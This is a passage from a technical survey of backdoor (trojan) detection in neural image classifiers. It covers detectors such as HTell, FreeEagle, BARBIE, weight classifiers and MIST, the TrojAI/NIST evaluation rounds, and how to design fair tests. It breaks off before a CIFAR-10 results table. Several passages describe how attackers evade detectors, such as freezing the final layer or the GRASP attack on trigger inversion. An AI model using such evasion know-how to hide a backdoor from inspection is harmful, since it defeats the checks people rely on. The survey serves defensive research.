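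HTell first passes a few pictures of random noise through the earlier layers to see what range the features take. It then draws random feature lists $h_1,\dots,h_N$ from a similar range and feeds them directly to the head. For most architectures, the score of class $i$ is its average probability:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}p(i\mid h_n)$$

If the highest $r_i$ exceeds a threshold, HTell flags the model and identifies the corresponding class as the target. On 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models, it had a true positive rate of 99.0% and a false positive rate of 2.1%, at about 13 milliseconds per model.

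These results also depend on calibration, for which the researchers trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored models. The random features have to suit the architecture. With features drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, HTell found 99.1% of backdoors in ResNet-18 networks but only 62.5% in EfficientNets. With normally distributed features, the rates were 81.3% and 96.8%, respectively.

The thresholds vary as well. In one test, the researchers attached new heads to a backdoored feature extractor and used a threshold of 0.179 for ten classes and 0.081 for 43. These thresholds differ even after adjusting for the number of classes, since the first is about 1.8 times an even share (0.1) and the second about 3.5 times (0.023).

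HTell needs a different score for backdoors without a single dominant target class, so a variant compares the whole list of $r_i$ with the average for clean models, much as DFBScanner does. It flagged 693 of 700 models with all-to-all backdoors and eight of 210 clean models. It also flagged 86 of 88 models backdoored by attacks that leave every training label correct, along with three of 30 clean models.

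Lower poisoning rates made detection somewhat harder. HTell found all 48 patch backdoors in three sizes of ResNet when the attacker poisoned 10% of the images, and 43 of 48 at 1%. The lower rate greatly reduces the label imbalance, so these results suggest that HTell responds to more than imbalance.

Freezing the head also defeats HTell, cutting its detection rate to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on traffic signs. In this study, freezing hardly affected accuracy or attack success. When Yu, Yin and colleagues instead fed the random features into the last block before the head, the detection rate recovered to about 90%. They did not test an attacker who also freezes that block.

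### FreeEagle and BARBIE: synthesised internal features

Two earlier detectors, which also need no images, start deeper in the network and construct features by optimisation. *FREEEAGLE* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cuts the network at an early or middle layer, such as the eighth layer of VGG16. For each class, it searches for features that the later layers assign to that class with high probability, then records the probabilities of all the other classes.

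In a backdoored model, the later layers have learned to let the trigger override the features of the source classes. Fu and colleagues expect this to leave a slight tendency towards the target class even without the trigger, perhaps a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.00001. FreeEagle therefore averages the probability that each class receives from the other classes' features. If $v$ is the list of these averages and $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are its lower and upper quartiles, the first version of the score is

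$$M=\frac{\max(v)-Q_3}{Q_3-Q_1}$$

One clean CIFAR-10 model had an $M$ of 0.96 and a backdoored model had 3.68, as expected, but another backdoored model had only 0.40. Even a clean network gives "cat" a high average because cats resemble dogs, and a weak backdoor can add a second high average that makes the first stand out less. Fu and colleagues therefore score each model by how far its $M$ is from a typical clean value, which they set to 1.0 for colour pictures. The three scores become 0.04, 2.68 and 0.60, so the clean model scores lowest.

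FreeEagle searches once per class but can examine every pair of source and target classes. It found 97% to 99% of all-to-one patch backdoors and 71% to 89% of patch backdoors that work only on particular source classes, with false positive rates of about 5% or less. Neural Cleanse found at most 23% of the source-specific patch backdoors. However, Fu and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each combination of dataset, trigger and type of label mapping, and a real defender doesn't know the trigger or the mapping.

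Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, measure how two classes' features compete when the network receives a mixture of both. For features $v_b$ and $v_k$ of classes $b$ and $k$, and with $T$ for the later part of the network, the relative competition score is

$$\operatorname{RCS}_{b\to k}=\min\{\beta : T((1-\beta)v_b+\beta v_k)=k\}$$

If a mixture must contain at least 65% of the features of $k$ before the network classifies it as $k$, the score is 0.65 and $b$ is the stronger class. In a preliminary test with real images, class averages in a clean VGG16 were about 0.44 to 0.52. The target class averaged 0.65 with an all-to-one backdoor and 0.17 with an input-dependent one. BARBIE treats unusually high or low scores as suspicious. It computes the scores from two sets of synthesised features and takes the normal range from clean models.

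Zhang and colleagues tested BARBIE on more than 10,000 models with 14 attacks and report better detection than seven other methods, with fewer false alarms. It did much worse in the DFBScanner study, even though Yu, Fang and colleagues retuned the earlier detectors for each architecture and dataset. BARBIE flagged 88% of backdoored models but also 59% of clean ones. FreeEagle flagged 38% of backdoored models and 12% of clean ones, and MM-BD flagged 39% and 21%. Yu, Fang and colleagues suggest that BARBIE's normal range doesn't cover clean models trained from many different random starts. No outside group has yet run a comparable test of DFBScanner or HTell.

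### Classifying all the weights

Another approach uses the weights of the whole network and lets a program learn which ones matter. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, arrange all of a model's weights in one long list $T$, a step known as flattening, and estimate the probability of a backdoor as

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u\cdot T+c)}}$$

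The program learns $u$ and $c$ from labelled clean and backdoored models. A network can have hundreds of millions of weights, so the full method first picks the 25 weight tables that best distinguish clean training models from backdoored ones, and then the 1,000 weights within those tables that do so best on their own. It also rescales each table to a standard spread.

Fine-tuning means training an existing network further for a new task. If the defender has the original network, the program subtracts that network's weights from the fine-tuned ones and examines only the changes. Huster and colleagues found that this made the classifier more reliable, especially together with rescaling, even though subtraction alone moves all the models by the same amount and so can't make them easier to separate with a flat boundary.

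The method needs about 50 training models with the same architecture as the inspected model. It is therefore not independent of architecture even in the weakest sense, because the defender can't compute a score for an unfamiliar architecture.

### Why the order of neurons matters

A network trained from a random start poses a further problem, because its neurons have no natural order. Consider a network with one input and two hidden neurons, where $\phi$ replaces negative numbers with zero:

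$$y = 3\,\phi(2x) + 5\,\phi(-x+4)$$

At $x=1$ the hidden neurons give 2 and 3, and the output is $3\times2+5\times3=21$. Swapping the two neurons just writes the sum in the other order, so the output is the same for every input. The list of weights, however, changes:

| Network | Incoming weights | Biases | Outgoing weights | Output at $x=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −1 | 0, 4 | 3, 5 | 21 |
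| Neurons swapped | −1, 2 | 4, 0 | 5, 3 | 21 |
| Only outgoing weights swapped | 2, −1 | 0, 4 | 5, 3 | 19 |

A linear classifier would treat the first two rows as different models. The neurons in a layer of 512 can be ordered in more than $10^{1000}$ ways, and training is equally likely to produce any of these orders.

Huster and colleagues sort the numbers within each table of weights. All three rows then become identical, with −1, 2 for the incoming weights, 0, 4 for the biases and 3, 5 for the outgoing weights. The third row computes a different function from the first two, but this difference is lost because sorting discards which numbers belong to the same neuron. Sorting also doesn't cancel some harmless changes. If the first neuron's incoming weight doubles to 4 and its outgoing weight halves to 1.5, the network computes the same function but the sorted lists differ.

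Despite these limits, sorting made a large difference for networks trained from scratch. The first four rows below come from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, and the last three from TrojAI's September 2022 image round, whose models all started from known networks:

| Architecture and data | Starting point | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, digits | random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
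| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, street scenes | known network | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, street scenes | known network | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, street scenes | known network | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Fine-tuning usually leaves the neurons in their original order, so sorting these models throws away useful information. How much this hurts detection is uncertain, because the sorted and unsorted versions both had an AUC of 0.99 on the round's hidden test models.

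Huster and colleagues also tested the detector on triggers it hadn't been trained on, using classifiers for small pictures of clothing. They trained it on models with a faint watermark and tested it on models with a checkerboard, then did the reverse. With sorting, the AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00. But the best of the published versions reached only 0.56 on a TrojAI object-detection round, where the training and test models had different triggers and other differences.

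### A weight score for any architecture

Reese and colleagues describe a weight-based backdoor detector from the research institute SRI that can handle different architectures. It summarises each layer's weights, and their eigenvalues, in histograms with 100 bins. The histograms don't depend on the order of neurons, and the network that classifies them doesn't depend on the order of layers, so the same detector can process networks of any size.

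It had an AUC of 0.68 on the September 2022 image round. Its designers suggest that the histograms may hold too little information and that the order of the layers may matter after all. Huster's unsorted method had an AUC of 0.99 on the same round, using a separate classifier for each architecture. The gap suggests that a detector can lose a lot of information when it reduces every network to a common format.

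Another version of the SRI detector reached 0.90. It used gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would affect the network's error on pictures with a trigger, and so show which weights matter when the backdoor is active. This version is not image-free, because the defender needs such pictures or good guesses at the trigger. On a harder object-detection round its AUC was 0.51, possibly because the pictures did not activate the backdoors.

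### Larger models and known originals

Weight analysis also tends to become less accurate as models grow. Researchers at the International Computer Science Institute found this when they trained a classifier on summary statistics of the weights, keeping the dataset and trigger type fixed. They argue that a small network needs most of its weights for its ordinary task, so a backdoor has to change some of them noticeably. A large network, they say, has spare capacity, so many tiny changes can add up to an effective backdoor.

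Reese and colleagues advise caution about this explanation. Larger models also supply more statistics, so the detector needs more training models to avoid learning accidental patterns. Architectures differ in other ways too, and backdoors may be easier to see in a ResNet than in a VGG network of similar size.

The final-layer methods don't follow the same trend. HTell found 94% of patch backdoors in ResNet-18, 100% in ResNet-34 and 92% in ResNet-50, and DFBScanner did worst on the small CNN6. These methods use only the end of the network, which grows much less than the network as a whole. The design of the last layers may therefore matter more to them than the total number of weights.

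Weight analysis is much easier, for models of any size, when the defender has the original model. Fine-tuned copies of one network usually have similar weights, so the defender can look for unusual changes instead of judging millions of unfamiliar weights. This comparison suits a realistic attack in which someone downloads a popular model, adds a backdoor and uploads it again under a similar name. An attacker can make the comparison harder by reordering the neurons, which doesn't change how the model behaves, or by training from scratch. TrojAI trained its models from scratch where it could, partly to make this comparison harder, and Reese and colleagues report that trigger inversion worked better than weight analysis on such models.

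## TrojAI: detectors tested on hidden models

In most of the studies described so far, the same researchers trained the models, chose the triggers and tuned the detector. The TrojAI programme separated these jobs. The US government's Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) paid several research teams to build detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested the detectors on models the teams could not see.

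The TrojAI programme began in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models for tasks ranging from image classification to malware detection, about half of them with backdoors. Five rounds tested detectors on 6,479 of these models, all image classifiers.

### How the test worked

For each round, NIST published a set of training models and revealed which ones had backdoors. It kept the test and holdout sets hidden. Each team packaged its detector as a self-contained program and uploaded it. NIST ran the program on its own machines without a network connection and posted the score on a public leaderboard. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes the basic design.

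Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so they could gradually tune their detectors to the test set by watching their scores. NIST could check for this with the holdout set. Because the detectors ran on NIST's machines, researchers could not examine difficult models by hand.

| Round | Date | Training models | Test models | Holdout models | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
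| 1 | June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | polygon patches, three architectures |
| 2 | August 2020 | 1,104 | 144 | 144 | colour filters, 23 architectures |
| 3 | December 2020 | 1,008 | 288 | 288 | adversarial training |
| 4 | February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | 288 | one-to-one mappings, conditional triggers |
| 11 | September 2022 | 288 | 216 | 216 | up to 130 classes and four triggers |

Round 1 used three convolutional architectures, Inception-v3, DenseNet-121 and ResNet50, according to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*. Round 11 included a vision transformer.

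In the early rounds, a program made the training pictures by placing an invented traffic sign on a photograph of a road. To plant a backdoor, it added a coloured polygon to the picture or applied an Instagram-style filter, then changed the label. The filters tested whether a detector could handle a trigger with no particular location.

Some triggers worked only on certain classes of sign, or only when the polygon had a certain colour or position, such as the bottom left of the sign. A red polygon might activate the backdoor while a blue one of the same shape did not. One model could also have several triggers, including two that made it misclassify the same source class as different target classes.

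False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. To limit them, NIST aimed for very accurate models and used adversarial training to make the models harder to fool by means other than a backdoor. The teams still had to add their own filters for false alarms.

### From cross-entropy to ROC-AUC

A detector in TrojAI returned a probability $p$ that a model had a backdoor. NIST first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which for one model is

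$$-\big[y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

where $y$ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one. The score is the average over all models, and lower is better. Always answering 0.5 gives about 0.69, and the early rounds set a target of half that, about 0.345.

Cross-entropy heavily penalises confident mistakes. Giving a clean model a 0.999 probability of having a backdoor produces a loss of 6.9, compared with 2.3 for a probability of 0.9. A detector that classifies 95 of 100 models correctly and always outputs 0.999 or 0.001 has an average cross-entropy of 0.346, which just misses the target. If it output 0.95 or 0.05 instead, its average would fall to 0.20 with the same classifications.

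Teams soon learned to adjust their probabilities in this way. In round 11, one team lowered its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 while its ROC-AUC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966. By contrast, a detector from Indiana University had a ROC-AUC of 0.71 in round 2, clearly better than chance, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, about nine times the score from always answering 0.5.

These problems led TrojAI to make ROC-AUC its main metric. Unlike cross-entropy, ROC-AUC does not test whether a probability of 0.9 means much the same for every model in a round, so it is less useful to anyone interested in a universal threshold.

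### How trigger inversion fared

Three teams reported ROC-AUCs for trigger inversion on the image rounds:

| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| 11 | – | 0.86 | – |

Each round mixed architectures, and from round 2 onward, each also mixed patch and filter triggers. A ROC-AUC of about 0.9 on such a mixture is better evidence than an average of separate results for each architecture.

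K-Arm, one of Purdue's methods, took 62% to 99% less time than Neural Cleanse and another earlier method that also searched every class. K-Arm chooses which class to work on next based on both the current size of its candidate trigger and how fast that trigger is shrinking. In one TrojAI model, the trigger for the true target class was larger than many others until the fifth round of the search, so a method that kept only the smallest candidates early on would have discarded it.

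Purdue also developed Ex-Ray to reduce false alarms. When a search finds a trigger that turns one class into another, Ex-Ray compares the internal features changed by the trigger with those that normally distinguish the two classes. If they largely match, it treats the trigger as a natural backdoor. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of three existing detectors by 2% to 41%.

SRI's TopoTrigger searches for patches that form few separate pieces, since a planted polygon is usually one connected shape. It also favours candidates that differ from those it has already found. A neural network then evaluates the candidates by their shape, colour and success at changing labels. SRI trained this network on labelled clean and backdoored models, and its accuracy rose by about 10% for each tenfold increase in the number of models. Although TopoTrigger uses trigger inversion, its final decision therefore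 depends on example models, as ArcGen's does.

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme, but Huster and colleagues' weight classifier did better in round 11.

### A theory of detectability

The Indiana team tried to explain mathematically why some backdoors are harder to detect. They compared two distributions of labelled images, one for the ordinary task and one for the task that a backdoored model learns. The distance $d$ between them is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of labelled images.

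Let $q$ be the share of triggered images in the backdoored task, and $a$ the share of images in the ordinary task that already look like triggered ones. Let $\Delta$, between 0 and 1, measure how much the attacker's labels for these images differ from the normal ones. If triggered images are at least as common in the backdoored task as in the ordinary one, the team's theorem can be written as

$$q-(1-\Delta)\,a \;\le\; d \;\le\; q$$

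Suppose 10% of the images in the backdoored task are triggered. If the trigger never occurs naturally, $a$ is zero and the distance is exactly 10%. If the trigger is an ordinary object that appears in 4% of pictures, and $\Delta$ is 0.75, the distance is between 9% and 10%. In both cases, the distance depends mainly on $q$.

An attacker can reduce $q$ by making the backdoor respond to fewer images, for example by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger. Many backdoors also respond to slightly altered triggers or change the model's predictions on some untriggered images, and both effects increase the distance.

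The theorem compares tasks, so it does not directly predict how well a particular detector will work. SRI's ROC-AUC rose from 0.91 in round 3 to 0.93 in round 4, and Purdue's fell only from 0.92 to 0.90, although by the theorem's reasoning the conditional triggers of round 4 should have been harder to detect. The teams had new training models for round 4 and had improved their methods, which may have offset any added difficulty.

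TrojAI researchers also designed GRASP, an attack meant to exploit how trigger inversion searches for triggers. The search follows gradients, so it depends on how quickly a model's output changes near a triggered image. GRASP alters this rate during training. Reese and colleagues report that the attack evades gradient-based inversion without making the backdoor less effective.

### Overfitting to the models and to the round

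Teams often did better on the public training models than on the hidden ones. Purdue's second, third and fourth submissions in round 4 did very well on the training models and poorly on both hidden sets. Its next submission was worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and beat the target.

There was little sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the test set. In the round 4 submissions that NIST examined, detectors did not perform clearly better on the test set than on the holdout set. NIST had reached a similar conclusion when it closed round 1, noting in *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) that several teams also met the target on the holdout models.

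Detectors did much worse on models from other rounds. NIST ran the detectors submitted to rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from all three rounds. Purdue's round 2 detectors worked somewhat on round 3 and poorly on round 4. Some of its round 3 detectors worked well on round 2, but none did well on round 4. A detector from the University of California, San Diego, did well on round 3 and poorly on rounds 2 and 4.

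Some of Purdue's round 4 detectors also did well on round 2 and moderately well on round 3. Reese and colleagues take this as a sign that detectors were becoming more general, but the Purdue team had already seen labelled models from those earlier rounds. Running a detector on later rounds is a better test of how it handles unfamiliar architectures and triggers, and detectors mostly did poorly there.

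These comparisons used cross-entropy, which makes it hard to tell whether a detector still ranked the new models correctly and needed only a new threshold, or whether its ranking failed too. Either way, the original probabilities were unreliable on a new round, which is a serious problem for someone with a single model to check.

### Which models were hard to judge

NIST also studied which properties of a model made detectors fail. For each detector, analysts trained a decision tree to predict whether the detector would classify a model correctly, using properties such as the architecture, the number of classes and the type of trigger. They then used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the properties that contributed to it, to estimate each property's effect.

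In round 4, changing the architecture shifted detection accuracy by an average of 0.5 percentage points, and changing the set of background photographs shifted it by 0.9 points. Changing the proportion of training images with the trigger shifted it by an average of 8.4 points. Reese and colleagues contradict themselves about the direction of this last effect. In their detailed analysis, they report that detection was harder when more images had the trigger, but in their summary they list lower proportions as the difficult case.

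Rounds 4 and 11 often gave different answers:

| Property of the model | Round 4 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | less accurate models were harder | more accurate models were harder |
| Number of classes | effect differed between the two teams | models with fewer than 15 classes were harder |
| Number of triggers | one trigger was harder for Purdue | little effect |
| Simulated fog and rain | low probabilities seemed harder | high probabilities were slightly harder |

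In round 11, detection accuracy averaged 76% for models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% for the others. The fog and rain results in round 4 are unreliable because NIST had not balanced these settings, which it corrected in round 11.

In round 11, detection accuracy was more than 20% lower on backdoored models without a filter trigger than on those with one. Polygons and filters confined to a small area were harder to detect than filters applied to the whole image. A method that searches for small patches should do better on the small triggers, but some teams in this round analysed weights instead, and a change to the whole image may leave a clearer trace there.

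Architecture had a small average effect in round 11 as well, but the average hides large differences for some teams:

| Team | MobileNetV2 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Computer Science Institute | 77% | 88% | 83% |
| Indiana | 67% | 95% | 77% |
| SRI | 84% | 83% | 76% |

Indiana's detectors were 28 percentage points more accurate on ResNet-50 than on MobileNetV2. SRI's detectors did about equally well on those two and worse on the transformer, although SRI's figures come from only two detectors and have wide margins of error. When detectors struggle with different architectures, the average effect of architecture can be small even if no detector works equally well on all of them.

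NIST's choice of detectors for this analysis probably also made architecture seem less important. It normally included only detectors with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.85 and a cross-entropy below 0.5. A detector that failed completely on a common architecture would have had trouble meeting these thresholds. The small effect of architecture therefore applies to detectors that had already succeeded on that round's mix of architectures.

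A separate analysis of round 4 used Tetrad, a program that searches data for possible causal relationships. It linked the best detector's scores to the number of triggers and the amount of adversarial training. Models with two triggers were easier to detect. Models with the middle of three levels of adversarial training were slightly easier to detect than those with the lowest or highest level. Detectors in round 11 were not very sensitive to adversarial training or the number of triggers.

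All these findings come from small samples. The settings in round 4 allowed about 900 million combinations, and the analysis covered about 300 models. NIST also tested how detectors responded to changes in their own settings, but mainly on tasks other than image classification.

### Combining detectors

Combining detectors should help if they make different mistakes. If three detectors are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right 89.6% of the time. If all three fail on the same models, the vote is right only 80% of the time.

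NIST combined the probabilities from the best submissions using LASSO, a form of linear regression that can give some detectors zero weight, and separately using a support vector machine, which can combine them in more complex ways. The next table gives cross-entropies for the best single detector and the better combination in each set. The last column gives the average correlation between the detectors' probabilities on the holdout set.

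| Round | Single, test | Combined, test | Single, holdout | Combined, holdout | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.303 | 0.189 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.324 | 0.266 | 0.383 | 0.414 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.299 | 0.165 | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.322 | 0.156 | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.76 |

The combinations performed clearly best on all four test sets, but these results are probably too optimistic because NIST appears to have fitted the combinations to the same test models. On the holdout sets, combining detectors reduced cross-entropy by 42% in round 3 and 22% in round 4. It made almost no difference in round 1 and increased cross-entropy by 8% in round 2.

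The gains were largest in the rounds where the detectors agreed least. This is consistent with the voting example, though four rounds are too few to establish a pattern. In round 2, the five best single detectors on the test set were all versions of Purdue's, so they probably shared weaknesses.

The combinations were also less stable. Between the test and holdout sets, cross-entropy changed, up or down, by an average of 8% for the best single detector, 52% for LASSO and 45% for the support vector machine. In round 2, the LASSO combination's cross-entropy rose from 0.267 on the test set to 0.716 on the holdout set, slightly worse than the score for always answering 0.5.

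Another experiment combined the teams' best submissions using a large set of decision trees, and tested each combination on models not used to fit it. Cross-entropy fell from 0.303 to 0.260 in round 1, from 0.300 to 0.204 in round 3 and from 0.322 to 0.228 in round 4, but rose slightly in round 2, from 0.324 to 0.334. Combining detectors can therefore help, but fitting the combination requires labelled models similar to the one under inspection.

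### How far the results extend

TrojAI provides strong evidence that some detectors work on models their designers have not seen, even when a round contains many architectures and two very different types of trigger. It provides much less evidence about unfamiliar types of model, because NIST produced each round's training, test and holdout models with the same process. The teams therefore had labelled examples of the types of architecture and trigger they would face, and could set a different threshold or train a separate detector for each architecture.

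The image rounds also covered a limited range of triggers. Polygons and filters varied in shape, colour and position, but there were no warps, blended patterns or input-dependent triggers. A high TrojAI score is therefore not evidence that a detector can find backdoors that use those triggers.

The images in rounds 1 to 4 were also artificial, each showing a computer-generated sign against an unrelated road scene. Changing the road photographs had little effect on detection, but this does not show how well the detectors would work on classifiers of faces, animals or medical scans, where classes can be much more alike.

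After rounds 3 and 4, NIST also had 2,702 trained models it had not used, which were either surplus or not accurate enough to include. Excluding inaccurate models made the test fairer, because a detector could otherwise flag a poorly trained model as backdoored. But someone who downloads a classifier may well encounter an inaccurate one.

NIST tried to run detectors from earlier rounds on the round 11 models, but the older detectors could not load them because of changes in PyTorch, the software library used to build the networks. It is therefore unknown how well a detector tuned in 2021 would have worked on the vision transformers of 2022.

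Reese and colleagues conclude that a technique that works for images often fails for language, and that adapting one to a new domain took the teams significant work.

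## How to test whether a detector works beyond one kind of attack

In TrojAI's image-classification rounds, the hidden test models came from the same process as the training models, so a detector could do well by learning what a round's backdoors had in common. A claim that a detector works for any architecture and trigger needs a harder test, in which the test models differ in known ways from the models used to tune the detector and nobody adjusts the threshold after seeing the results.

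### What to hold out

Kolouri and colleagues tuned their detector on ten patches and tested it on ten others of the same size. A test like this shows that a detector hasn't just memorised particular patches, but it reveals little about warps. To learn about unfamiliar kinds of model, the tester has to hold out whole families, for example like this:

| | For building and tuning | For the final test only |
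|---|---|---|
| Trigger | patches, blended patterns | warps, colour filters, input-dependent triggers |
| Architecture | ResNets, VGG networks | MobileNets and EfficientNets, vision transformers |
| Label mapping | all-to-one | one-to-one, all-to-all, arbitrary |
| Way of inserting the backdoor | poisoned training data | control over training, edited weights |

The detector's designers can use the models in the first column however they like, but they see nothing from the second column until they have submitted a finished detector.

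A tester should change one factor at a time before changing several together, so that a failure can be traced to its cause. The weight classifier of Huster and colleagues was nearly perfect on TrojAI's round 11 but close to chance on the object-detection round, which had new triggers. The backdoors in that round were detectable, since another team reached an AUC of 0.93 with a form of trigger inversion. But the new triggers may not be the only cause of the classifier's failure. The test models also differed from the training models in other ways, and the sorted version of the classifier still did well in the clothing experiment, where only the trigger changed.

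A tester could divide triggers into families using the categories that *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies to 20 attacks. These are based on four criteria, which are whether the trigger is visible, whether it covers part or all of the picture, whether it adds a pattern or transforms the picture in some other way, and whether it makes the same change every time. A white square and a yellow sticker match on all four criteria, while a warp differs from them on every one.

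Architectures also come in families. ArcGen did poorly on EfficientNetB0 unless its training models included MobileNetV2, which uses the same kind of building block. Holding out only one of the two would make the test too easy.

A detector can fail on a familiar trigger if the attacker changes the label mapping or the way the backdoor is inserted. Neural Cleanse failed on patch triggers with a one-to-one label mapping, and DFBScanner missed most backdoors when the attacker froze the final layer during poisoning.

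Combinations of new factors need their own test. Meta Neural Trojan Detection, for example, handled unfamiliar warps well in familiar architectures but much less well in new ones. Four factors, each either familiar or new, give 16 groups of models to test.

### Varying the settings within a family

Detection difficulty can vary as much between two patch triggers as between a patch and a warp. Abad and colleagues compared earlier studies, which used poisoning rates from 0.5% to 50% and patches from a single pixel to a quarter of the image. A detector that finds the larger patches at a 10% poisoning rate may miss small ones at 0.5%.

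Testing every combination of settings quickly uses up the available models. Abad and colleagues combined three patch sizes, five positions and three colours with four poisoning rates and four architectures. As a result, 10,800 of their 11,120 backdoored models had patches, and only 320 had warps or sample-specific triggers. An average over all these models would almost entirely reflect how well a detector finds patches. A tester can avoid this by reporting each trigger type separately and giving the types equal weight in any average.

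Drawing the settings at random covers a wide range with fewer models. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a pool of 288 object detectors in which each backdoored model had a randomly drawn trigger pattern, size, position and poisoning rate. The researchers kept a backdoored model only if its backdoor worked.

Testers need to check that each backdoor works, because the same attack can succeed on one dataset and fail on another. *TROJANZOO* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that a faint 3 × 3 patch worked on 72% of CIFAR-10 images, while a 7 × 7 patch of the same faintness worked on only 11% of images from a ten-class set of ImageNet photographs, about what random guessing would give. A detector that labels this second model clean has not missed a working backdoor. Attack success also varied with architecture. It was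 generally highest on ResNet18, lower on DenseNet121 and lowest on VGG13, so a low detection rate on VGG13 could mean that the detector is poor or that the backdoors are weak.

It is better to put weak backdoors in a separate group and report their attack success rates than to discard them all, because an attacker may be content with a trigger that works half the time. MM-BD found fewer backdoors as the attack success rate fell, and a test limited to strong backdoors would not have shown this.

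### Clean models with different training

A test needs as much variety in its clean models as in its backdoored ones, or its false positive rate will apply only to one way of training. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, a 2026 study of language models, the detector flagged every backdoored model and no clean ones until the researchers trained some clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Two of six clean models then scored about 5% above the threshold. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, but the paper acknowledges that its published false positive rate came entirely from one training recipe.

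A tester could train image classifiers with different learning rates, training lengths and class balances, and with and without adversarial training. Class imbalance caused false alarms for MM-BD, and changing the logits can alter a TRODO score even when every prediction stays the same.

Some clean models should also be trained in nearly the same way as the backdoored ones. For example, if an attack adds 5,000 warped and mislabelled pictures, the tester can train a clean model on the same warped pictures with correct labels. A detector that flags both models is responding to the unusual pictures. If the attack gives one class far more examples than the others, another clean model should be trained on data with the same imbalance but no trigger.

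### One threshold, chosen in advance

A detector can rank models perfectly within each architecture and still have no threshold that works for all of them, as the earlier example with invented scores showed. Its AUC was 1 for each of two architectures but 0.75 for both together. The loss comes entirely from pairs that mix the two architectures. These make up half of all pairs of a backdoored and a clean model, and only half of them are in the right order. With more architectures, mixed pairs are more common and the pooled AUC can fall further. If $k$ architectures have equal numbers of models and their score ranges never overlap, then

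$$\text{pooled AUC} = \frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2k}$$

For 12 architectures this is 0.54, barely above chance, although the AUC for every single architecture is still 1.0.

Pooling results across architectures can also make a detector look better than it is. If most of the clean models were convolutional networks and most of the backdoored ones were transformers, a score that only separated transformers from convolutional networks would have a high AUC. The proportion of backdoored models should therefore be the same for each architecture.

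Choosing the threshold after seeing the results inflates accuracy. Suppose a useless detector gives random scores to ten clean and ten backdoored models. Its expected accuracy is 50% if the threshold is chosen beforehand, but about 62% if the tester picks whichever threshold works best on those 20 models. Choosing a separate threshold for each trigger in this way inflates the accuracy on every trigger by a similar amount.

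A defender normally has no examples of the kind of backdoor they need to detect, so a realistic threshold comes from clean tuning models or a formula. For example, the detector's designers might choose a value that 1% of their clean models exceed. Testing on clean models with new architectures and training methods then shows how far the false positive rate departs from 1%.

### MIST: checking an update against an earlier model

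In *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026) compared four detectors on eight types of attack. Their own detector, MIST, is for companies that retrain a classifier on new data they can't fully check. It compares the classifier before and after the update and tests whether it changed more than it would in a clean update.

1. The defender splits the original, trusted training data into two halves, trains a network on the first half and fine-tunes it on the second. The defender does this 15 times with different splits.
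2. For each class, MIST takes the clean test pictures that the network assigns to that class. It makes a histogram of the values in the last convolutional layer before the non-linear function, called a spectrum.
3. It measures the distance between each class's spectrum before and after fine-tuning, which gives a list of ten distances for a ten-class model.
4. From the 15 lists, it calculates the average $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the distances vary and how they vary together.

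For a real update with distances $x$, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

$$D^2=(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

If the classes vary independently, this is the sum of each class's squared distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. A clean update of a ten-class model should score about 10. If a backdoor moves one class five standard deviations from the average, that class adds 25 and the other nine add about 9, for a total of about 34.

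MIST flags the update if $D^2$ exceeds a value that only 0.1% of clean updates should reach, assuming the distances follow a normal distribution. This threshold, 29.6 for ten classes, comes from a formula, and MIST uses no backdoored models for tuning, so all eight attacks were new to it.

The 0.1% figure is less certain because it also depends on 15 examples being enough to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. For the 43 classes of traffic sign, 15 lists can't determine all of $\Sigma$, so MIST has to use a standard approximation.

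MIST also needs far more access than most detectors. The defender must have a trusted earlier version of the model, its original training data, a clean test set and a small clean sample of the new data. Someone who has downloaded a single classifier usually has none of these. The comparison favours MIST because the three rival detectors did not use the earlier version, and Pasini and colleagues say the results should be read with this in mind.

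### Reading the CIFAR-10 results

The table shows how many of ten backdoored CIFAR-10 models each detector flagged. ABS stimulates individual neurons and looks for any that push many images towards one class.

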